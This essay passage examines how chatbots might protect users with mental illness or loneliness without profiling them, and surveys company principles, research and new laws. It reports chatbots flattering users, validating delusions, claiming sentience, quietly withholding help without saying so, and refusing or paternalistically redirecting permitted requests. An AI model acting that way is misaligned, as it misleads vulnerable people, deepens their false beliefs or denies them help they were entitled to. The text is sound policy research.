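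Other users wanted more protection. A user with anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request, which made the anxiety worse. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions or prompts for reducing flattery, and one user had told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. A chatbot isn't being paternalistic when it challenges someone who asked for that. The difficult case is a user who asks for bluntness on Monday and begs for reassurance on Thursday. If a manic episode began on Wednesday, Monday's request is probably a better guide to what she wants, but she might just have changed her mind.

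### Being disbelieved because of a diagnosis

People with a psychiatric diagnosis often find that others take their word less seriously. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice makes a listener believe a speaker less than they should. For example, a doctor may attribute a patient's chest pain to her anxiety and fail to examine her heart. A chatbot that knows about a user's diagnosis could make the same mistake with every subject the user raises.

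Even psychiatrists sometimes mistake a true belief for a delusion. They call this the Martha Mitchell effect, after the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general, whose claims about wrongdoing in the White House sounded deranged to many people until the Watergate investigation confirmed much of what she said. The woman in the earlier examples was wrong that a colleague was reading her emails, but another woman with the same complaint and a diagnosis of schizophrenia might be right.

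Ignoring her diagnosis entirely would also be unreasonable, since it makes some explanations more likely. Suppose 40% of people without such a diagnosis who make this complaint are right, but only 20% of those with one. A chatbot that treats the complaint as a symptom whenever the user has the diagnosis will be correct four times out of five. The fifth time, it will treat a woman's true complaint as a symptom, which has probably happened to her before. It could instead say that it can't tell whether anyone has read her emails and suggest that she check her account's login history. That reply is suitable whether or not she is right, and it doesn't depend on her diagnosis.

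The tests described earlier support the concern about contempt, because some simulated users received stigmatising and dismissive replies. Such replies can also be counterproductive. If a man already believes that everyone thinks he is mad, and a chatbot starts speaking to him slowly and carefully, he may take this as evidence that he is right.

Defenders of adaptation can reply that good clinicians routinely treat patients differently without looking down on them. A psychiatrist doesn't insult a patient with bipolar disorder by asking how she is sleeping before discussing her business plan, just as a doctor doesn't insult a patient with diabetes by asking about sugar. Giving everybody identical replies can be disrespectful if it means ignoring what a person has said about her own illness.

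I find this reply convincing for users who have told the chatbot about their condition and want it to take that into account. It is weaker when software has inferred the condition. A patient normally knows what her psychiatrist thinks is wrong, can argue about it, and can ask for a second opinion. A user may not know that a chatbot has classified her, in which case she can't dispute the classification or seek another opinion. The chatbot could partly fix this by telling her what it has noticed, for example that she has mentioned not sleeping for two nights, and asking what she makes of it. She could then correct any misunderstanding, and the chatbot would not need to tell her she is ill.

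### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles that favour users' autonomy and warn against paternalism. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic uses in training Claude, says that Claude should treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, while also caring about their long-term wellbeing. OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and lets them override many of its models' default behaviours.

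Anthropic relies more on judgement, while OpenAI relies more on ranked rules and worked examples. Askell and colleagues say people have learned to recognise both flattery and paternalism as bad for a relationship. They accept reliance on Claude that the user "would endorse on reflection". Claude can therefore support someone who leans on it emotionally, but it should also show that it cares whether the person has other sources of support.

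The reflection test resembles soft paternalism because it gives priority to what people want when they are thinking clearly. It works fairly well for mania, since many people regret what they did during an episode. It is riskier with the lonely man, because the model has to predict what he would think on reflection, and may predict that he would agree with the model.

OpenAI is stricter about relationships. Its models may not form any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones, and because this is a root-level rule, neither users nor other companies building on the models can override it. For a lonely adult who knows exactly what he is giving up, that is hard paternalism. He still has considerable freedom under the rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user confesses romantic feelings for the chatbot and asks if that is okay, and the recommended reply is yes, as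 long as the feelings don't harm real relationships or cause the user to withdraw from life.

In OpenAI's examples of how to respond to delusions, the response depends on the user's distress. A user who calmly states that newscasters can read his thoughts gets a gentle question about times when the news didn't match his thoughts. If he adds that this is stressing him and asks why the newscasters are targeting him, the recommended reply does not explain their motives and suggests a clinician or someone he trusts. OpenAI marks the gentle question as inadequate in that case. This is close to the threshold rule, which calls for stronger measures when the signs are stronger. But the gentle reply begins with "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link", which he could easily take as agreement.

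Under the guidance on mental health, the model should avoid judgement, stigma and dismissiveness, should not offer diagnoses, and should never change the subject or end the conversation. It should encourage users to seek further help when appropriate. Askell and colleagues are warier of this last step. They argue that a model trained to always recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

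In OpenAI's recommended reply to the Iceland example, the chatbot neither finds the flights nor says that it won't. This fits poorly with OpenAI's own rule against quietly applying instructions in a way that misleads the user. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should be open about not helping, even if it doesn't give its reasons, and they object to watered-down answers that hide what is missing. They also want Claude to respect a person's decision to take up a legal but very dangerous activity or a risky personal venture, though it can express concern. For a traveller who is well, that would mean mentioning the lack of sleep and finding the flights.

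Askell and colleagues come closest to the threshold rule when they suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. They apply this mainly to requests that a few people might misuse, such as which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but it also works for vulnerability. Using the invented numbers in the table, a question about sleep would be justified if more than 20 of the 1,000 people asking for flights to Iceland after two sleepless nights were manic. Refusing to discuss the trip would be justified only if more than 500 were. Anthropic also wants Claude to take more care in consumer products than when a developer is probably testing it, because vulnerable people are more likely to be using consumer products. This adjusts *p* for the setting without labelling any individual user as vulnerable.

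Models may not behave as these documents intend. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' published specifications and what their models do. It gives the example of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which was sycophantic even though OpenAI's specification already prohibited sycophancy. Both companies acknowledge that their models can fall short. OpenAI has revised its guide since the October 2025 version described here, most recently in August 2026, when it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

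## Protecting vulnerable users without identifying them

A developer can protect vulnerable users without working out who they are. It can make its chatbot less flattering to everybody, train it to answer worrying messages well whoever sends them, limit how people use it, or let users set up protection for themselves. These options avoid most of the privacy problems of inferring a user's mental state. But each has drawbacks for someone, and researchers have tested most of them only on simulated users or not at all.

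### Less flattery for everyone

Reducing flattery for all users is a population strategy in Rose's sense, and it reaches people whom no detector would find. One way to do it is to change the reward in training. Suppose the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every reply that endorses a false belief. The earlier formula of Shapira and colleagues for the growth of flattery then becomes

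change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × [Cov(*A*, *r*) − λ × Var(*A*)].

On any one question, training stops adding flattery when the penalty λ equals the gap between the average scores of endorsing and correcting replies. If endorsing replies score 0.3 points higher, a penalty of 0.3 is enough, and a larger penalty reduces flattery. The difficulty is knowing which replies to penalise, because there is an answer key for a factual question but not for something like a quarrel between sisters.

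Commercial models already do fairly well on some tests. Jiang and colleagues found that all eight commercial models they tested, mostly smaller and cheaper versions, reversed a judgement to suit the user in at most 17.5% of cases, while three of the open models did so about half the time. Across all 17 models, the rate was 7% for environmental choices and 13% for health, but 32% for relationships and the workplace. A model with a low average rate can therefore still flatter users more often on the personal subjects that lonely or distressed people are likely to raise.

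A developer can also give the model a standing instruction, the same for every user, to put safety first. Aquilina and colleagues compared such an instruction with the earlier method of checking for delusion and writing a recommendation. With simulated users who were distressed but not deluded, the standing instruction raised four open models' odds of suggesting help by 71%, and the check raised them by 91%. With deluded users, only the check clearly reduced validation of the delusion. A general instruction may be nearly as good as individual assessment for ordinary distress, but not for delusions.

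A chatbot can flatter less without becoming colder. GPT-5.5 validated delusions about as rarely as Claude Haiku 4.5 but was less dismissive of deluded users' feelings, scoring 0.38 for dismissiveness against Claude's 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2. Human raters agreed only weakly about what counted as dismissive, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A less flattering chatbot may still be less popular. In the trial where Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a style, just over half preferred flattery. Jiang and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to eliminate flattery because it keeps users engaged. If only one company reduced it, that company's most dependent users could switch to a more flattering competitor and be no safer.

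Software can check the chatbot's replies instead of assessing users. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest a program that scores each reply for risk and softens the risky ones before the user sees them. A false alarm would then make a reply slightly duller, rather than wrongly label someone as vulnerable. But flattery is hard to spot in a single reply. The best of the 14 detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested would rank a random flattering reply above a random honest one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors did worse on models they hadn't been trained on. The test was deliberately hard, because the detectors weren't given the user's message and the models were instructed not to mention the user's preference. A checker inside a real product could use both sides of the conversation.

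### Empathy without agreement

Clinicians who treat psychosis have to comfort people without confirming their delusions. Aquilina and colleagues use the clinical term non-collusive empathy for this. The clinician acknowledges that the experience is real and distressing to the patient, avoids agreeing with the belief, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and further help. Bluntly contradicting the patient is also a mistake, because it can make them defensive and damage the relationship treatment depends on. Psychiatrists in acute care tend to ask what a patient believes and how it affects them, and are cautious about questioning whether it is true.

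Suppose a man writes late at night that his neighbour has been tapping messages to him through the wall for three nights. He is frightened and wants to know how to tap back. A bad reply would be: "That sounds terrifying, and you're right to take it seriously. Try repeating the pattern and write down what changes." This is kind, but it treats the taps as messages and gives him a reason to stay awake for more of them.

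It would be better to reply, "Three nights of that must be frightening, and you sound worn out. I can't tell what's making the noise, but nothing you've described shows it's a message for you, so I wouldn't tap back. Have you slept at all? Is there somebody who could stay with you tonight, or a doctor you could ring in the morning?"

The chatbot can give the better reply without deciding whether the man is ill. If the neighbour really is banging on the wall to annoy him, the advice is still reasonable, and few people would resent a question about sleep. The reply does express doubt sooner than a psychiatrist might. A psychiatrist can leave the question open until the next appointment, but if a chatbot says nothing about the belief, the man may take that as agreement.

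Learning to be warm doesn't by itself teach a model to comfort users without endorsing their delusions. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, 73% to 81% of the open models' emotionally validating replies to deluded users also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. With users who were only distressed, the figure was 28% to 38%. The researchers suggest training on examples that reward a model for comforting the user while refusing to endorse the belief.

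The clinical practice is well established, but nobody has shown that it keeps chatbot users healthy, and it is better suited to delusions than to loneliness. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that making a chatbot more empathetic to reduce one kind of harm could increase emotional dependence. For example, a lonely man might stop calling his friends even if every reply he gets from the chatbot is faultless.

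### Limits on time, memory and claims of sentience

California's Adam's Law sets unusually detailed limits on companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), from July 2027 the default settings for users under 18 must limit each session to one hour and daily use to two, turn off push notifications, and stop the chatbot from using past conversations in new ones. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious or discouraging breaks.

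A developer could apply the same limits to adults without knowing anything about them. Shorter sessions could help because safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. In 2023, Microsoft found that its Bing chatbot strayed from its intended tone in long conversations, and Morrin and colleagues describe how the company temporarily capped session length. The later finding that GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often after hundreds of extra messages suggests that the problem persists.

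A two-hour limit would affect very few people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, even the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day. The limit would have interrupted the man who talked to ChatGPT through six nearly sleepless nights, but he could have opened another company's chatbot. Even Adam's Law counts only the time a child spends with one company's chatbots.

Ending a conversation can also do harm. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. They point to evidence that people often improve during a supported call to a crisis line and that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement. They accept that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Still, users should probably get some warning before a session limit takes effect, and the limit shouldn't cut off somebody who has just mentioned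 suicide.

Reminders to take a break are gentler but probably weaker. California's existing law, SB 243, requires one at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. At one exchange every two minutes, a teenager would get through 90 exchanges before the first reminder. That is close to the 100 exchanges in which Chandra and colleagues' simulated users could become sure of a falsehood. Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. California's reminders also tell users that the chatbot isn't human, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

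The evidence for limiting memory is better. Guo and colleagues found that stored memories made models more willing to grant dangerous requests. Summaries may have a similar effect. When Aquilina and colleagues had open models summarise the conversation before each reply, the odds that the models suggested help fell by 39%. The models also seemed to validate delusions more, perhaps because the summaries repeated the delusions to them.

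Turning memory off makes users explain themselves again and prevents the chatbot from detecting a gradual decline. Adam's Law reduces the second problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety, which would presumably allow something like OpenAI's safety summaries.

Most users would lose almost nothing if chatbots were barred from claiming to be sentient, though some companion app users enjoy the pretence. The rule could matter a great deal to a few people. In the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot claimed or implied sentience in about a fifth of its messages. But the rule wouldn't help a man who thinks the chatbot is an ordinary program that has checked his physics and found it brilliant.

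### Choices users make in advance

Users can also choose their own protection while they are well. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask for blunt replies, block the app after midnight, name her sister as a trusted contact, and write a note for the chatbot to show her if she says she no longer needs lithium. She would be identifying herself as vulnerable, but by choice, and her settings would not affect other users.

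Psychiatric patients can write advance statements about how they want doctors to treat them in a crisis, often with a clinician's help. When de Jong and colleagues pooled randomised trials of such statements in 2016, they found that patients who had them were 23% less likely to be admitted to hospital against their will. This is somewhat encouraging for notes that users write to a chatbot, but those notes may do less because no clinician is involved.

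Gambling is a closer comparison, because the user has to resist a product that is always available. Under self-exclusion, gamblers ask a casino or betting site to turn them away for a fixed period. In 2000, Robert Ladouceur and colleagues reported on a study of 220 people who had signed up at a casino in Quebec. Among those who had excluded themselves before, about 30% said they had stopped gambling completely while excluded, but 36% said they had gone back to the casino. The study relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have stopped anyway.

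Two features of British gambling rules might work for chatbots. The first is a single self-exclusion register, GAMSTOP, which covers every licensed gambling site so that an excluded gambler can't switch to another one. People exclude themselves for at least six months and can't cancel early. An equivalent register for chatbots would be a list of people who consider themselves vulnerable, and storing such data would be risky. The second feature, a delay on raising deposit limits, is easier to copy. Customers can lower a limit at once but must wait at least a day to raise it. A chatbot could likewise tighten a user's settings immediately but wait two days to loosen them, so that a user in a manic episode couldn't remove her midnight cutoff at 1 a.m.

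Few people may use such settings. Only 11 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis had an earlier episode that could have alerted them to the risk. If three in ten of those 11 had set up protection, it would have covered about three patients. A developer could reach more people by offering the settings to everyone who opens an account, or by making the safer choice the default.

### Stronger action on stronger evidence

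A graded system starts with unobtrusive responses and takes stronger action only as the evidence grows. Suppose a man writes that he doesn't seem to need sleep any more. The chatbot asks how long this has been going on. He then says that he has quit his job and stopped taking his lithium, so the chatbot tells him it is worried and suggests that he ring his prescriber. Finally, he writes that nothing can hurt him now and he is going up to the roof to prove it. The chatbot urges him to stay inside, offers to connect him to emergency help, and alerts his trusted contact if he has named one. At each step, it responds to what he has just written and needs no stored profile.

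A hypothetical calculation shows how the evidence might build up. Suppose 0.07% of users are manic and each of the three messages is 30 times as likely to come from a manic user as from anyone else. If the messages are independent evidence, the chance that he is manic rises to 2% after the first message, 39% after the second and 95% after the third. Under the threshold rule and its invented values, a 2% chance is just enough to justify a question about sleep, 39% a suggestion to see a doctor, and 95% an alert.

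Real messages wouldn't be independent, and a novelist might write all three. But a graded system can correct its mistakes easily, because the novelist can explain after the first question. It can also interrupt too often, and Morrin and colleagues warn that users may find frequent interventions intrusive and leave. They propose supervised experiments to compare ways of ending or redirecting conversations, but no such results are available yet.

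### What the law requires developers to detect

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Serious mental illness can count as a disability, but a recent bereavement or a week of bad sleep probably doesn't fall into any of these categories. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't escape it just by saying it meant no harm.

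The Act doesn't oblige a company to find out who is vulnerable. It is less clear whether a chatbot that flatters everybody equally "exploits" anyone's vulnerability. Exploitation would be much easier to show for the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation, which encouraged harmful wishes only in susceptible users.

Twelve American states require more detection. By September 2026 they had passed companion chatbot laws, all of which require companies to detect statements about suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a graded response, with stronger steps when the signs are repeated or severe. In October, New York added another law, which bans a dozen unsafe features for minors, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe'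 chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

| Law | Whom it protects | What the developer must detect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | Nothing |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Statements about suicide or self-harm |
| Adam's Law, mainly from July 2027 | Under-18s | Age, unless it protects everyone; credible and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm |
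| New York's October 2026 law, from January 2027 | Under-18s | Age |
| Oregon's law, from 2027 | All users, with extra duties for minors | Statements about suicide or self-harm, including repeated ones |
| Colorado's law, from 2027 | All users, with extra duties for minors | Statements about suicide or self-harm, signs of repeated or severe crisis, and age |

Tobey and colleagues don't mention any duty to detect delusions, grief or loneliness, although some states require companies' protocols to cover severe emotional crises. So these laws mostly require companies to respond to dangerous statements and estimate age, not to judge who is prone to psychosis.

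Adam's Law is the clearest legal example of protecting people without identifying them, because a company can skip even the age check if it gives everybody the protections meant for children, including the limits on flattery. This option may be unpopular, since adults would be limited to two hours a day until the company knew they were adults. New York instead requires companies to verify users' ages by several methods, at least one of which can't rely on a government identity document, and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

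The rules on flattery itself are narrow. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes an earlier draft, which targeted replies that validate what users want in order to keep them engaged. The final wording clearly covers telling a child that her poem is a masterpiece, but it may not cover the more dangerous reply of calmly agreeing that her classmates are poisoning her lunch. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists building emotional dependency among the features New York bans, with penalties of up to $25,000. Neither law requires protections for adults, although half of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were older than about 27.

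Congress could change much of this. A Senate committee has advanced four proposals on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots, and the House has passed a rival package, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were also negotiating a broader draft that would override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, the override could remove some of the state duties before they take effect.

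The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely on consumer protection law. Levy says they accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. A company could answer a charge of deception by describing its product more honestly to everyone, without detecting who is vulnerable.

### Whom each option misses

Each protection leaves out somebody whom another might reach.

| Protection | Main cost to other users | Somebody it misses |
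|---|---|---|
| Less flattery for everyone | Less encouragement | A man misled by true facts that all favour his theory |
| Non-collusive empathy | Some unneeded concern | A woman who asks how to check a room for microphones and never says why |
| Time limits | Interrupted conversations | A man who talks for 20 minutes a day for a year |
| No memory between conversations | Repeating themselves | A woman who becomes deluded during one long night |
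| Choices made in advance | Almost none | A man who doesn't know that his uncle had schizophrenia |
| Graded responses | Some unnecessary questions | A man who plans something dangerous and writes very little |

Using all six together would still miss some people, because a reply with nothing wrong in it can harm a particular person. Suppose the man who thinks he has made a great scientific discovery writes that a friend keeps belittling his work, and asks how to end the friendship kindly. The chatbot suggests being brief and honest and not listing old grievances. It hasn't praised him or endorsed a false belief. The exchange takes two minutes, and nothing he wrote suggests a crisis. The same answer would be good advice for most people who ask this question.

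But this friend is the only person who doubts the discovery. In the earlier worked example, the man ended up 88% sure of the discovery without his friend's doubts, instead of 10% with them. Morrin and colleagues note that people can deteriorate by withdrawing from others even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. A chatbot could ask everyone who wants to drop a friend what the friend has been saying, and most could answer in a sentence or two. The question would help this man only if he described the criticism fairly and the chatbot was willing to tell him that his friend might be right.
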